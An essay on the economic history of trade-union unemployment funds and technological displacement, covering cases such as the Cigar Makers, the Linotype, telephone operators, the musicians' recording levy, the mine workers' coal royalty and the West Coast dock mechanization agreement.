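Tramping benefit was an early way of spreading risk between places. If work was short in Bolton and plentiful in Leeds, helping a man reach Leeds was cheaper than supporting him in Bolton while he was idle. Southall considers the system adequate for the job losses of the industrial revolution, when industries moved quickly and decline was local. In the formula, this corresponds to a low correlation between towns.

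Unemployment was high in the crises of the 1840s, especially in 1848, and a man was unlikely to find a job by travelling or by waiting a few months. Unions needed to support more members, for longer, in the places where they lived, which took much more money. The early societies had often charged a shilling a month. If a fund spent nothing on sickness, funerals or anything else, that would pay ten shillings a week to about one member in forty-four. The Engineers and the unions that copied them charged a shilling a week, enough on the same assumption for one in eleven.

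Besides charging higher dues, these unions prepared for a depression through their wage policy, which gave them some influence over how many of their members were out of work. Southall explains that if a union refused every wage cut in a slump, many of its members would be idle while employers offered work at lower rates, and the union would lose many members. Accepting some cuts therefore protected the fund as well as jobs.

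By the recession of 1908–09 these arrangements were half a century old. Unemployment peaked at 9.5%, by Cohen's figures. To pay ten shillings a week to that many members, a union would have needed slightly more than a shilling a week from each of the others, with nothing left for sick pay or pensions. In 1909 the registered unions, including those with no out-of-work benefit, took in £2,925,008 and spent £3,027,522. They spent £904,104 of this on out-of-work pay, nearly four times as much as on dispute pay. The unions could cover the shortfall of about £102,500, or roughly one shilling per member, from savings. This was a respectable result for a deep recession, though the national totals may hide much heavier losses in engineering and shipbuilding.

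### The Cigar Makers in the depression of the 1890s

The accounts of the Cigar Makers' International Union show how a long depression, which lasted until 1897, affected its benefit fund. The benefit of three dollars a week was three years old when the depression began.

| Year | Out-of-work benefit paid | Cost per member |
|---|---|---|
| 1892 | $17,461 | $0.65 |
| 1893 | $89,403 | $3.34 |
| 1894 | $174,517 | $6.27 |
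| 1895 | $166,377 | $5.99 |
| 1896 | $175,767 | $6.43 |
| 1897 | $117,471 | $4.46 |
| 1898 | $70,198 | $2.65 |
| 1899 | $38,037 | $1.31 |
| 1900 | $23,897 | $0.70 |

The cost of out-of-work benefit per member rose almost tenfold in four years. Membership stayed close to 27,000, so nearly all of the increase came from members claiming more. The union paid two-thirds of its out-of-work benefit for 1890 to 1906 in the five years from 1893 to 1897. A treasurer who had set dues based on 1890 to 1892 would have expected to pay less than a dollar per member.

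The union survived partly because its rules kept claims well below the true level of unemployment. Even in 1896, $6.43 per member was only about two weeks' benefit. Nobody could claim during the closed seasons, which took up more than twenty weeks of the year. The union also kept all its money in a single fund, so it could spend whatever it had on the most urgent claims without having to borrow between separate funds for strikes, funerals and unemployment.

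In 1896 the union also cut the yearly maximum from $72 to $54. The cost per member fell by nearly a third in 1897. The cut must have contributed, but costs kept falling for three more years without another cut, so the recovery in trade probably did more. The lower limit took money from the members who had been out of work longest. Many of them were older men whom employers hired only when trade was very brisk, and who drew the full amount every year.

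Adolph Strasser, the union's president, later said its members had come through the depression with only slight wage cuts, and he credited the benefits. The German-language printers of the Typographia, who faced typesetting machines as well as the slump, had a harder time. Their costs reached $14.33 per member in the year to June 1894, and that July they cut their weekly benefit from six dollars to five.

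The Cigar Makers abandoned their unemployment benefit in 1920, after thirty years, because so many members were out of work (Andrews, 1923, *Trade Union Out-of-Work Benefits*). They still excused unemployed members from paying dues, but in 1927 they turned that help into a loan.

### American funds from 1914 to 1933

By the 1920s few national unions in the United States paid a cash benefit, and those that did were soon in difficulty. The Diamond Workers, which had about 600 members in 1922, set up an out-of-work fund in 1912 with $600 and a levy of ten cents a week. A depression in 1914 and 1915 forced the union to transfer another $22,600 from its general fund. It paid no benefit in 1916, and it charged working members an extra dollar a week to revive the fund. From 1912 to 1921 the levies raised $46,281 and the benefits cost $90,432. The union's president, Andries Meyer, told Andrews that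 no trade union could maintain an adequate system in the long run.

The Potters, with 9,200 members, had even less time to prepare. They began paying benefits in April 1921, during a slump, and in the first financial year they spent about $143,000 and took in $52,662. The Lithographers normally paid three dollars a week for at most ten weeks a year. In the same slump they ignored the ten-week limit and drew on their general funds, which they could afford because they had held only two strikes in their history.

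The Iron Molders, a union of foundry workers, had chosen a cheaper kind of help. The union covered unemployed members' dues, so that they kept their rights to sick pay and other benefits, but paid them nothing directly. Each working member contributed one cent a week. In 1907 the fund held $125,021, and the officers refused to treat this as surplus because the scheme had never been through a depression. In 1921 the union excused 778,826 weekly payments, equal to a full year's dues for about 15,000 members. This cost $467,895, nearly four times the 1907 reserve. Andrews notes that this help kept the union together but could not support a family.

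Andrews concluded that workers' own contributions had not been enough, and that workers could not rely on union benefits in prolonged unemployment. He was secretary of an association that campaigned for labour legislation, so he had a reason to find voluntary funds inadequate. But the unions themselves reported the deficits he cites, and a government survey a few years later, *Beneficial Activities of American Trade-Unions* (Parker, 1928), found little recovery. Parker knew of only three national unions still paying direct unemployment benefits. One represented about eighty siderographers, who made engraved steel plates for printing. Another was the Diamond Workers, whose secretary called the benefit "a losing game". Local unions were more active. Eight branches of the photo-engravers, who made printing plates for illustrations, paid out $434,808 between 1923 and 1927.

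When the Depression came, most of the remaining union unemployment plans were local and concentrated in printing and related trades. *Security of job tenure and trade-union out-of-work benefits* (Kiehel, 1937) finds that these plans covered seasonal unemployment and seldom replaced as much as half of a member's earnings. Even well-established unions could not maintain adequate plans when unemployment lasted. By 1934, according to the Committee on Economic Security, fewer than 100,000 American union members were covered by any unemployment reserve, and employers paid for some of those reserves.

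The photo-engravers and the electrotypers, who also made printing plates, were exceptions. Between 1930 and 1933 they raised enough from working members to support the unemployed adequately. Kiehel describes both groups as highly skilled workers in trades with little mechanization, and adds that unions generally set up such plans only where they already controlled the available jobs. Working members still had to contribute a lot. If 30% of a union is unemployed and the fund replaces half their wages, each working member has to give up 21% of his pay. Few unions could have collected that much, especially from members who could leave.

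### Who paid to keep a fund going

A fund in difficulty had several ways to stay solvent, and each put the cost on different people.

| Measure | Example | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extra levy | In 1927 a division of the American commercial telegraphers charged full-time workers in Chicago a dollar a week for five weeks | Members still in work |
| Lower limit on benefit | The Cigar Makers' cut from $72 to $54 a year | Members out of work longest |
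| No benefit for a time | The Diamond Workers in 1916 | Everyone out of work that year, however much they had paid in |
| Borrowing from other union funds | In 1896 the American carpenters moved $19,000 from two other funds to pay benefit claims | All members, who had less money behind them for other purposes |
| Help with dues only | The Iron Molders | Unemployed members' households, and working members through a small levy |
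| Sharing out the work | British coal mines that cut everyone's hours | Workers who kept their jobs but lost some pay |

A levy protected the unemployed best, but it depended on working members' willingness to keep paying when their own jobs might be at risk. It also raised the least money when unemployment was highest, because fewer members were left to pay. Benefit cuts were more reliable, since unemployed members had few ways to resist. Neither measure was popular, and the Committee on Economic Security observes that higher contributions and lower benefits both meet great opposition in a depression, which is why public schemes usually ended up with a government loan or subsidy.

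Sharing the work prevented some claims. In April 1921, when about 15% of insured British workers had no job, another 9% were working organised short time. If their employers had dismissed some of them and kept the rest on full hours, more people would have needed full benefit. But short time is possible only where employers agree to it and the work is easy to divide. It also doesn't help people who have already lost their jobs.

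Some unions in the American clothing trades persuaded employers to pay instead. Cap manufacturers contributed 3% of their payroll, and the fund paid unemployed men ten dollars a week and women seven, for up to seven weeks a year. After a prosperous first year, the New York fund raised the weekly benefit to thirteen dollars for men and ten for women. About eight months later, Parker reports, delegates at the union's convention heard that the reserve was "already dwindling very fast". Employer contributions relieved the workers, but members still tended to lose work at the same time. The funds in Chicago's men's clothing industry were more cautious and adjusted benefits to the money available. This kept the funds solvent but left workers uncertain how much they would receive in a bad season.

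### Could British union funds have survived between the wars?

Southall, who thinks highly of the craft unions' schemes, concedes in a note that sustained mass unemployment between the wars might have destroyed them. The state had taken over most of the risk by then, so nobody can know. He adds that the unions had already shown a remarkable ability to adapt.

The size of the shock is the main reason to expect a collapse. The Ministry of Labour Gazette's *Employment, Wages, Cost of Living, and Trade Disputes in February* (1934) puts unemployment among insured men at 25.9% in February 1933 and 21% a year later. The rate at the 1908–09 peak had been 9.5%. A fund that replaced between a quarter and a third of wages, as the Engineers' had, would have needed about 3% of each working member's wage in 1908–09, and between 9% and 12% in February 1933. The Engineers' members had paid roughly 3% of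 their wages for all their benefits combined. These figures overstate the cost somewhat, because craft unions reduced the benefit for men who had been out of work for many weeks. But a reduced benefit would have been a poor substitute for wages in a slump that lasted years.

The American record is similar, although American unions were weaker and had smaller schemes. So is the record of public insurance, which had compulsory contributions and far larger pools. The Committee on Economic Security found that unemployed people across Europe used up their benefit entitlements and governments had to cover what contributions could not.

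A union fund could, however, lose a great deal of money without going bankrupt as an insurance company would. It had never promised a fixed future benefit, so it could cut payments and raise levies until its accounts balanced. The union could also accept lower wages, which might have kept more members in work. The photo-engravers and electrotypers showed that a union could pay adequate benefits even through the worst years of the Depression if its trade was secure enough and its members were willing to pay.

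The British funds would probably have divided in the same way. Unions in steadier trades could have kept their funds going by raising dues. In the worst-hit trades, the funds might well have survived but paid unemployed members too little to live on or to let them refuse jobs below the standard rate.

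## What happened when a machine replaced the trade?

Funds that survived a slump did so by holding out until employers hired again and members resumed paying, but when a machine takes over the work, most of the old jobs never come back.

A hypothetical union of 1,000 members pays ten shillings a week to anyone out of work, and a machine eliminates 100 of its members' jobs every year. If displaced members draw benefit until they find another job in the trade, each working member has to pay just over a shilling a week in the first year and more than four shillings in the third, which would have been at least a tenth of a skilled engineer's wage. If payments instead stop after fourteen weeks, the first hundred claimants cost each remaining member less than fourpence a week over the year. The fund can afford this, but a man who has lost his trade for good gets only £7.

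Displacement also leaves fewer members to pay for other benefits. Members who give up the trade stop paying dues, and young people have little reason to enter it, while the older members still expect sick pay and pensions. If 100 pensioners draw eight shillings a week, 900 working members can support them for about elevenpence each. If only 450 are left, each must pay about one shilling and ninepence. Parker found in 1928 that American unions in declining trades were generally reducing their benefits or abolishing them. Few of their funds had any actuarial basis. A union usually added a sum to the dues and raised it if it proved too small, which works only while there are enough members to pay.

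The end of the Cigar Makers' benefit in 1920 may be an example, because it came a few years after cigar-making machines began to spread. But a general slump was also beginning, and that could equally explain why so many members were out of work.

Some workers kept their jobs but could no longer live on the wages. Britain's hand-loom weavers, who competed with the power loom in the first half of the nineteenth century, are the best-known case. A weaver whose piece rate had fallen was still employed, so an out-of-work benefit would have paid him nothing. He also had less and less to contribute to any mutual aid fund.

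### Compositors and the Linotype

In 1887 compositors still set type much as they had in the sixteenth century, picking out each letter by hand. The Linotype let an operator cast whole lines of type from a keyboard. Barnett's *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926) traces its introduction in the United States and Canada, where about 7,500 machines were in use by January 1904. An operator set type four times as fast as a hand compositor. After allowing for extra shifts and shorter hours, Barnett calculates that the machines were doing the work of 36,000 hand compositors.

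Far fewer than 36,000 people lost their jobs. In fifteen New York offices surveyed in 1895, the number of printers had fallen from 1,512 to 968 after 293 machines were installed, a loss of fewer than two jobs per machine. Employers had their own hand compositors operate the machines, and these men were still slow at the keyboard. Cheaper typesetting also led newspapers to set more type. The worst years were 1894 to 1896, when publishers were installing machines quickly in the middle of a depression. From 1897 the growth in printing more than made up for the jobs the machines eliminated. Printers and publishers generally believed that by 1900 the newspapers that had bought Linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers as before.

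The International Typographical Union, the main American printers' union, decided early not to fight the Linotype. In 1888, when there were fewer than a hundred of the machines in the two countries, it recommended that its local unions recognise them and try to have members operate them at the same pay as hand compositors. The next year it made hiring trained printers a rule. Local unions agreed to lower wages while a man was learning, and several of the larger ones bought or rented machines for members to practise on. The union kept apprentices off the machines almost entirely until 1903, to save the new jobs for men who had lost old ones.

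The printers who switched to the Linotype did well. In the ten largest American cities, a hand compositor on day work who set type at the average speed earned about $3.96 for ten hours in 1891. In 1904, a Linotype operator on the union's minimum rate earned about $4.08 for eight hours. Publishers did not strongly resist the shorter day, because they needed most of their typesetting capacity in the last few hours before going to press.

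Samuel Gompers and the economist John Commons credited this result to the union's strength. Commons argued that without the union, employers would have replaced compositors with girls trained for three months. Barnett disagrees, and his evidence is better. Employers in several cities tried unskilled operators and gave them up. Non-union offices, which were free to hire anyone, also chose printers, and so did employers in every other country that adopted the Linotype. A good operator needed nearly everything a hand compositor knew, and had to use it faster. The union probably did more to secure the terms, including the training period and the eight-hour day, than to secure the jobs.

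Its policy did little for older men. Those who could not work the keyboard fast enough made up most of the unemployed, and they had specialised so heavily in setting plain text that other branches of printing would not take them. Some moved to small towns the machine had not yet reached, and others left the trade.

The national union had no out-of-work benefit for them and relied on sharing the work. A printer with a regular job could give some of his days to a substitute, and in several cities the local union limited everyone to five days a week so that substitutes got more work. This worked for a few years, but as hand-setting offices closed, more substitutes competed for fewer days. Some large local unions also raised special levies. From October 1895 the New York union paid its unemployed members four dollars a week, about what a hand compositor there could earn in one full day, for up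 to eight weeks a year.

The union's president, William Prescott, asked the 1894 convention for a national out-of-work benefit and called the neglect of the older men criminal, but the members never adopted one. Barnett doubts that it would have helped much, since these men could not have stayed in the trade and were better off leaving early than after a few more precarious years. That argument is reasonable for a man of forty who could learn another job, but much weaker for a man of sixty, who needed an income more than a push to retrain. The union opened a home for aged printers in 1892 and had begun to pay old-age pensions by 1908, but the pensions came more than a decade after the worst of the displacement.

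### Why the German-language printers' costs stayed high

The Typographia, the German-language union, paid an out-of-work benefit, and its accounts cover the whole period when the Linotype was introduced. In October 1893 a fifth of its members were unemployed. Barnett thinks the proportion in the much larger Typographical Union was far lower, though he has no exact figure.

| Year to June | Members | Out-of-work benefit paid | Cost per member |
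|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 1,233 | $4,315 | $3.47 |
| 1891 | 1,322 | $6,067 | $4.58 |
| 1892 | 1,382 | $9,360 | $6.77 |
| 1893 | 1,380 | $7,835 | $5.67 |
| 1894 | 1,204 | $17,263 | $14.33 |
| 1895 | 1,092 | $9,464 | $8.66 |
| 1896 | 1,115 | $7,812 | $7.00 |
| 1897 | 1,083 | $8,485 | $7.83 |
| 1898 | 1,100 | $8,603 | $7.82 |
| 1899 | 1,071 | $11,135 | $10.39 |
| 1900 | 1,044 | $8,703 | $8.33 |

The Cigar Makers' cost per member fell by almost nine-tenths between 1896 and 1900 as trade recovered, while the Typographia's rose. The Typographia's membership was shrinking and was older on average than the Cigar Makers'. In both unions, some older men drew the full benefit every year, as if it were a small pension.

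The shrinking membership explains only about a third of the rise in the average cost per member, from about $5.00 in 1890–92 to $8.26 in 1896–1900. If the union had paid out the same total each year, dividing it among fewer members would have raised the cost to about $6.08. The rest of the increase came from higher total payments, even though the union had cut the weekly benefit in 1894. Longer time limits may have contributed, since members could now claim for sixteen weeks a year, up from twelve in the mid-1880s.

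Ageing could account for some of the higher claims, but later figures make it doubtful that it accounts for all of them. From 1903 to 1906 the cost per member was lower, between $4.86 and $5.82, even though membership had slipped below 1,000 and there is no sign that the union had become younger. If age and decline had been driving the cost, it should have kept rising. Barnett treats 1903 as the end of the Linotype's introduction, so the fall came about when one would expect if the machine had been a major cause. Trade may also have been better, or some of the heaviest claimants may have died or taken the lump sum the union offered to older members who retired.

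The Linotype can't be the whole explanation either, because English-language printers faced the same machine and their trade had largely recovered by 1900. Their market was growing, while German printing in the United States was shrinking along with German immigration. Most likely, the machine eliminated jobs in both languages, and only English-language printing grew enough to replace them. The figures cannot show how much each cause contributed, because they do not separate claims by age or reason for job loss.

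The fund survived. Working members could afford its cost of $8.26 a year, which was about two days' pay at the New York rate for hand compositors. The cost was this low partly because no claimant could draw more than $80 a year in the late 1890s, or about twenty days' pay.

### When members could not run the machine

Barnett compared the Linotype with three other machines, one that planed building stone and two that made bottles. The results varied enormously:

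| Machine | Labour saved | Who ran it | Demand for the product | Effect on the hand workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | One operator did the work of about four | Hand compositors | Grew quickly | Few left the trade for good, mostly older men |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | Fairly little, in a small part of the trade | Some glass blowers, at lower rates | Grew quickly | A few lost their places |
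| Stone-planer | One machine did the work of seven or eight | Few skilled cutters | Did not grow | About half lost the trade by 1915 |
| Automatic bottle machine | Very much | Unskilled workers | Grew very quickly | Blowers and semi-automatic operators fell from nearly 10,000 in 1907 to about 1,500 in 1924 |

Demand for bottles grew very quickly, but this did not save the bottle blowers' jobs. Barnett concludes that the most important factors are how much labour the machine saves and how fast it spreads through the trade. A union has almost no influence over either. Operating the machine kept many workers employed where one operator replaced four men, but it would have kept very few bottle blowers employed.

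The stonecutters tried to stop the planing machine. In Chicago they struck in 1896 to limit planers to eight hours a day, and again in 1898 to make employers hire at least four hand cutters for each machine, though they settled for two. In June 1899 they shut down every planer in the city, machinery worth more than $100,000, and kept them idle until after a building strike in 1900. Elsewhere, local unions refused to handle stone that planers had cut in other cities. These actions delayed the machine's adoption, but the union did not use the time to help its members into other work. Employers moved work to non-union yards. Stone became cheaper, but builders turned to concrete and terra cotta, so the lower price created no new jobs for cutters.

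The national stonecutters' union could not afford to support displaced cutters. Until 1913 it charged twenty-five cents a month, and its only regular benefit was a payment of $60 to $150 when a member died. But the cutters who remained in the trade got wage increases almost as large as those in similar trades, because the other building unions helped them enforce their rates.

The bottle blowers tried to compete on price. When one manufacturer of fruit jars started running a plant with non-union men, the union cut its rates by 45% to keep control of his other plants. He brought in machines the next year anyway. From 1909 the union cut rates on every kind of bottle that the automatic machine could also make. The cuts kept more blowers employed for a time, but machines soon took over that work too. Blowers' wages barely rose between 1907 and 1924, while those of most American workers more than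 doubled.

In Britain, Sidney and Beatrice Webb's *Industrial Democracy* had warned unions against cutting hand rates to compete with machines. As Barnett summarises their argument, the handmade product is usually better at first, so it can keep a market of its own. If hand workers compete on price, they have to accept repeated cuts as the machine improves, their work gets worse, and they lose the customers who would have paid for quality. Barnett finds that this did not apply to any of the machines he studied, because their products sold just as well as handmade ones. But the Webbs' advice could still be right for a simpler reason. Prescott calculated that hand compositors would need to cut their rates by 40 to 60% to compete with the Linotype, and at that price they could live better from almost any unskilled job.

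Barnett accepts one exception. If the machine affects only a small part of a trade and is only slightly cheaper, a union might cut rates moderately and stop taking apprentices while the affected workers move to other branches. The bottle blowers had no time for such a gradual adjustment. Their employers had invested heavily in hand plants and would have broken with the union if it had refused the cuts.

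Barnett thought limiting apprentices was the most effective way for a union to reduce displacement. If nobody new enters the trade, retirements can absorb some of the lost jobs without anyone being dismissed. But a benefit fund needs young members' dues, so a union that closed its trade to newcomers would have protected its existing members' jobs while weakening its fund.

Retraining created another conflict of interest. None of the unions organised transfers for members from the branches that the machine had taken over to those it had not reached. Retraining would have cost money or required lower wages during training, and many newly trained men could have pushed down wages in the branches that were still safe. Barnett thinks the unions mainly wanted to protect conditions for members who still had jobs, and that they were much better at this than at preventing displacement. If the same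 members had controlled a fund, they would have had the same reason to help displaced colleagues leave the trade, and little reason to help them compete for the remaining jobs.

### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

Historical union records contain much more about who stayed in a trade than about what happened to those who left. Researchers can follow individual workers through the automation of the American telephone network. In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next twenty years, in exchanges serving more than half the network, the telephone company AT&T replaced most local operators with equipment that let callers dial for themselves.

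Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched to dial telephones by 1940. Cities of this size usually switched the whole system at once, and the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80%. A fund limited to one city's operators could not have coped with so many claims. With half its members out of work, each member still working would have had to pay in as much as a claimant received, and with 80% out, four times as much.

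Fewer women were dismissed than these figures suggest, for two reasons. Preparing an exchange for dial service took two or three years, and up to 40% of operators left each year. At that upper rate, if everyone was equally likely to leave, just over a third of the original staff would have remained after two years. A company that knew the changeover date could have avoided many dismissals by filling vacancies with temporary staff.

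Feigenbaum and Gross traced the women who were operators before the change, using family trees on a genealogy website to link census records across marriages and name changes. They followed more than 27,000 operators for ten years and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods, in cities that did and did not automate.

Automation made operators about eight percentage points less likely to be doing the same job ten years later, a drop of about a third from the usual rate. Few moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to private switchboards. Those still working were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Women who had been over 25 suffered most and were about seven points less likely to have any job. The effects on younger women's employment were smaller and less certain. Many operators would have stopped work within ten years anyway,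 so these averages understate the loss to women who had wanted to make a career of it.

Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 1933 government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found jobs elsewhere, most often in shops, in offices or on private switchboards. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find work for the operators. Help of this kind probably mattered more than a few weeks' benefit would have, but 27 of the 78 had still neither returned to the telephone company nor found other work.

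The next generation did much better. Young women who reached working age after a city had automated were just as likely to have a job as those before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, and more worked in restaurants and other food service, which paid less. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The wage records are limited, but they show no clear fall in young women's pay.

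Movement to other work therefore helped new entrants most, since they had not yet committed to switchboard work. Older operators needed support most, and their losses still showed in the census up to ten years later, long after any union benefit of the period would have run out. A union fund would also have struggled to pay for that support, because the young women who might have contributed to it were now working in offices and restaurants.

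Even for new entrants, the recovery depended on other employers wanting to hire. Displacement seems to have outweighed new jobs in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which offered young women fewer alternatives, and in places where the Great Depression had left demand weak. Compositors had also faced a new machine during a depression, between 1894 and 1896.

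## Could the gains from machines be made to pay the displaced?

In the mid-twentieth century, several American unions got employers to pay into funds for workers threatened by new technology. A levy-funded scheme like these collects a charge on output, machines or employers instead of members' dues, so its income does not automatically fall as a trade loses workers.

Suppose 1,000 workers make 100,000 units a week, and then a machine doubles the number each worker can make. Before the machine, dues of a dollar a week and a levy of one cent a unit would both have raised $1,000. Afterwards, the result depends on how many units the employers can sell:

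| Units sold per week | Jobs left | Income from dues | Income from levy | Levy income per displaced worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 400 | $400 | $800 | $1.33 |
| 100,000 | 500 | $500 | $1,000 | $2.00 |
| 120,000 | 600 | $600 | $1,200 | $3.00 |

The levy raises twice as much as dues in all three cases, but its income still falls when sales fall, which is also when the most people need support. To pay each of 500 displaced workers $20 a week, the levy would have to be ten cents a unit instead of one, and employers would have to agree to pay it.

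### The musicians' recording ban

Sound films, radio and records put many American musicians out of work in the 1920s and 1930s. Copyright law gave composers some rights over recordings of their music but gave performers none (Music Performance Trust Fund, 2022). A radio station could buy a record once and play it as often as it liked instead of hiring a band.

James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, decided to cut off the supply of recordings. *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953) describes how he tried to bring everyone who could break a ban into the union. The Boston Symphony, the most important non-union orchestra, held out longest. The union made RCA Victor stop recording it, kept it off the radio and barred union soloists from playing with it. The orchestra yielded in November 1942, three months after the ban began. The British musicians' union helped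 by blocking exports of records to America.

In February 1943 the union demanded a fee on every record, to go into a fund for reducing unemployment among musicians. The companies objected that they would be paying musicians they had never employed. This was true, but it was also the best reason for a levy. A violinist who lost his job because a radio station switched to records had never worked for the company that made them, so a fund based on employers' duties to their own staff would have collected nothing from that company.

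The companies could wait at first because they had stockpiled recordings, and a wartime shortage of shellac limited how many records they could press anyway. Decca settled in September 1943, and most of the others followed. Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944. In the meantime, Petrillo defied an order from the National War Labor Board and a personal request from President Roosevelt to end the ban. By November, shellac was easier to get, Decca was recording almost all the new songs, and the violinist Jascha Heifetz had given up his exclusive contract with RCA Victor and signed with Decca. The union won because it controlled nearly all the players and the companies were competing for them.

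The fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record (about 0.7% of the price) to five cents on a two-dollar one (2.5%). By the end of 1947 it had raised more than $4.5 million. The union divided the money among its local branches, which hired members to give free concerts in schools, veterans' hospitals and other institutions. In the first round most branches received $10.43 per member, about a quarter of the $41.25 paid for a three-hour recording session, so the fund offered occasional work rather than an income. Some members complained that branches gave the jobs to favourites instead of the unemployed, though Leiter thinks many of the complainers simply had a grudge.

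The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 made it illegal for employers to pay into a fund that the union alone controlled. Petrillo called a second ban, which lasted for most of 1948. The companies had stockpiled more recordings this time, and foreign and bootleg records weakened the ban further. In December the two sides agreed to replace the old fund with the Music Performance Trust Fund, which would have an independent trustee. It would still pay for free concerts, but it could hire nonunion musicians.

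### The recording musicians' revolt

The trust distributed $900,000 in 1950 and expected to distribute about $6.2 million in 1958–59, according to Variety (1958). But the musicians who made the recordings increasingly saw this money as their own. They were a small minority in the union. Of its 216,000 members in 1947, only about 32,400 made their living entirely from music, and the many small-town branches could outvote those in the big cities where the professionals worked.

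Burlingame (1997) tells the story from the recording musicians' side in *For the Record*, which their own association published. In 1954 the union won a 10% pay rise for recording sessions and diverted all of it to the trust. The next year it also diverted the $25 that film musicians had received whenever a studio sold one of their films to television. Musicians in Los Angeles rebelled in 1956 and later sued.

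A *Reader's Digest* article that year, which Burlingame quotes, attacked the trust for spreading $2,080,000 among 179,000 beneficiaries, an average of $11.60 each. This was misleading because 179,000 was the number of jobs the trust financed in 1955, according to Variety (1956), and one musician could have had several of them. The $11.60 was roughly what a musician earned for a single concert. The critics had a better point about who got the work, since many of the union's members had other occupations and had not lost their livelihoods to records.

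In 1958 the rebels formed a rival union, the Musicians Guild of America, and won the right to represent Hollywood's film musicians by 580 votes to 484. The record levy had gone into a fund for musicians who had lost work to recordings. To bring the rebels back, the Federation agreed in 1961 that half of the levy should go as extra pay to the musicians who had played on the records.

The trust still exists. Its income exceeded $20 million a year in the early 1980s but later fell because people were buying fewer records. The New York Sun's *Concert Fund Dries Up*, published in the 2000s, reported income of $3.4 million. The levy now also covers streaming. The Music Performance Trust Fund's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) shows grants of about $4.6 million towards 4,728 free performances, or just under $1,000 each. Three companies supplied 97% of the levy.

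### A royalty on every ton of coal

The United Mine Workers of America paid for medical care and pensions with a levy on coal. In 1945 the union asked for ten cents a ton, and the mine operators refused, according to e-WV, an online encyclopedia of West Virginia. The miners went on strike in April 1946. President Truman seized the mines, and the union's president, John L. Lewis, negotiated a royalty of five cents a ton with the government. By October 1952 he had raised it to forty cents.

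In the fund's early years, according to a late-1970s history in the magazine Southern Exposure, its doctors found men with crushed backs and limbs who had been bedridden for years, and sent them to some of the best rehabilitation centres in the country. By the end of 1955 the fund had paid to rehabilitate 97,000 disabled miners. About 6,500 of them returned to mining, 15,000 found work in other industries and 5,800 became self-employed. The fund also built ten hospitals in the Appalachian coalfields, where there had been very few good ones.

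Meanwhile, machines were replacing miners. The number of union miners fell from 400,000 in 1945 to 200,000 in 1955 and 90,000 in the early 1960s. A fund financed by fixed dues would have lost more than three-quarters of its income. The royalty avoided this because the fund received forty cents per ton of coal, however few men mined it.

But in the late 1950s the mines also began to produce less coal, and the royalty stayed at forty cents. On a single day in 1960, the fund withdrew health cards from 35,000 miners who had been out of work for more than a year. Thousands of widows and other dependants lost theirs too. The levy was supposed to use the gains from mechanisation to protect miners, yet those out of work longest were among the first to lose that protection. In 1962 the fund put its hospitals up for sale. A Presbyterian church body bought them for $8 million, almost all of it federal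 money.

The trustees could make these cuts because the agreements behind the fund had never guaranteed specific benefits, as a federal appeals court noted in *Pennsylvania Mines Corp. v. Holland*. Craft unions had used the same freedom to survive slumps. But the miners had no say in the sale of the hospitals, and some went on unofficial strikes to protest. Lewis chaired the three trustees, and the supposedly neutral trustee was his close confidante.

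A later union president, Tony Boyle, kept at least $14 million, and perhaps as much as $75 million, of the fund's money in no-interest accounts at a bank the union controlled. In 1971 a federal judge ruled against the trustees in a lawsuit on behalf of 17,000 miners and widows. He ordered a new board and banned financial dealings that gave the union or the operators a side benefit.

In the late 2010s, E&E News' *Mining union faces 'life-and-death' test* reported that fewer than 8,000 union members still mined coal, while more than 120,000 retirees relied on the union's health and pension funds. Since 1995, the federal government had helped cover retirees' health costs with interest on money it had raised through a fee on all coal companies.

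### Selling work rules on the West Coast docks

The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represented dockworkers on the Pacific coast, had rules that made loading a ship slow and labour-intensive. The rules limited the size of loads, set the number of men in a gang and sometimes required men to handle the same cargo more than once. In 1960 the union sold most of these restrictions to the employers on terms set out in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960).

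The employers could now change their methods and bring in machines, as long as they did not endanger or overwork anyone. In return they agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million from an earlier deal, for a total of $29 million. Each year, $3 million was for early retirement, lump sums and death benefits, and the other $2 million could back a guarantee of weekly pay.

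The guarantee covered only hours that men lost because of the new methods, not those lost to a fall in trade. This sensibly limited correlated risk, since a shipping slump would have hit every port at once. In a slow week, though, it might be hard to tell why men had lost hours. If the money ran short, all benefits would fall in proportion. The employers could also withhold up to $13,650 for each day of a stoppage that broke the agreement, so the union gave up much of its freedom to strike over new machines.

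The employers paid a fixed sum rather than a charge on each ton, so a fall in trade could not reduce the payments. But the men also got no more if mechanisation saved more than expected. *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, on the San Francisco history website FoundSF, estimates that the employers saved about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. That is roughly seven dollars for every dollar they paid into the fund.

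Only men who were already fully registered in 1960 were entitled to anything from the fund. It excluded casual workers, anyone who registered later, and "B" men, who were partly registered and came second in line for work. Lincoln Fairley, a former research director of the union, wrote in a 1979 passage quoted by Air Freight News that nobody had been laid off and that earnings had risen. He also acknowledged that membership had declined. Membership could have declined without layoffs if older men retired and few new ones replaced them. In that case, much of the loss would have fallen on people who never got a registered job.

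The bargain did not end disputes over job security. In 1971, 15,000 longshoremen began the first coast-wide strike in 23 years, partly over a pay guarantee. But those who stayed on the docks have done well. Full-time registered workers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*, and employers still have the right to introduce new technology.

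### Armour's Automation Fund

Armour and Company, a large meatpacker, agreed to a much smaller fund with its two main unions in 1959, when it was modernising and closing old plants. Armour paid into it one cent for every hundred pounds of meat it shipped, up to $500,000. *Records, 1959-1970*, an archive listing on SNAC, describes a committee of company, union and neutral members that looked for remedies and helped workers at plants that were closing. When the Oklahoma City plant shut, the committee had researchers survey the plant's former workers to find out what had happened to them.

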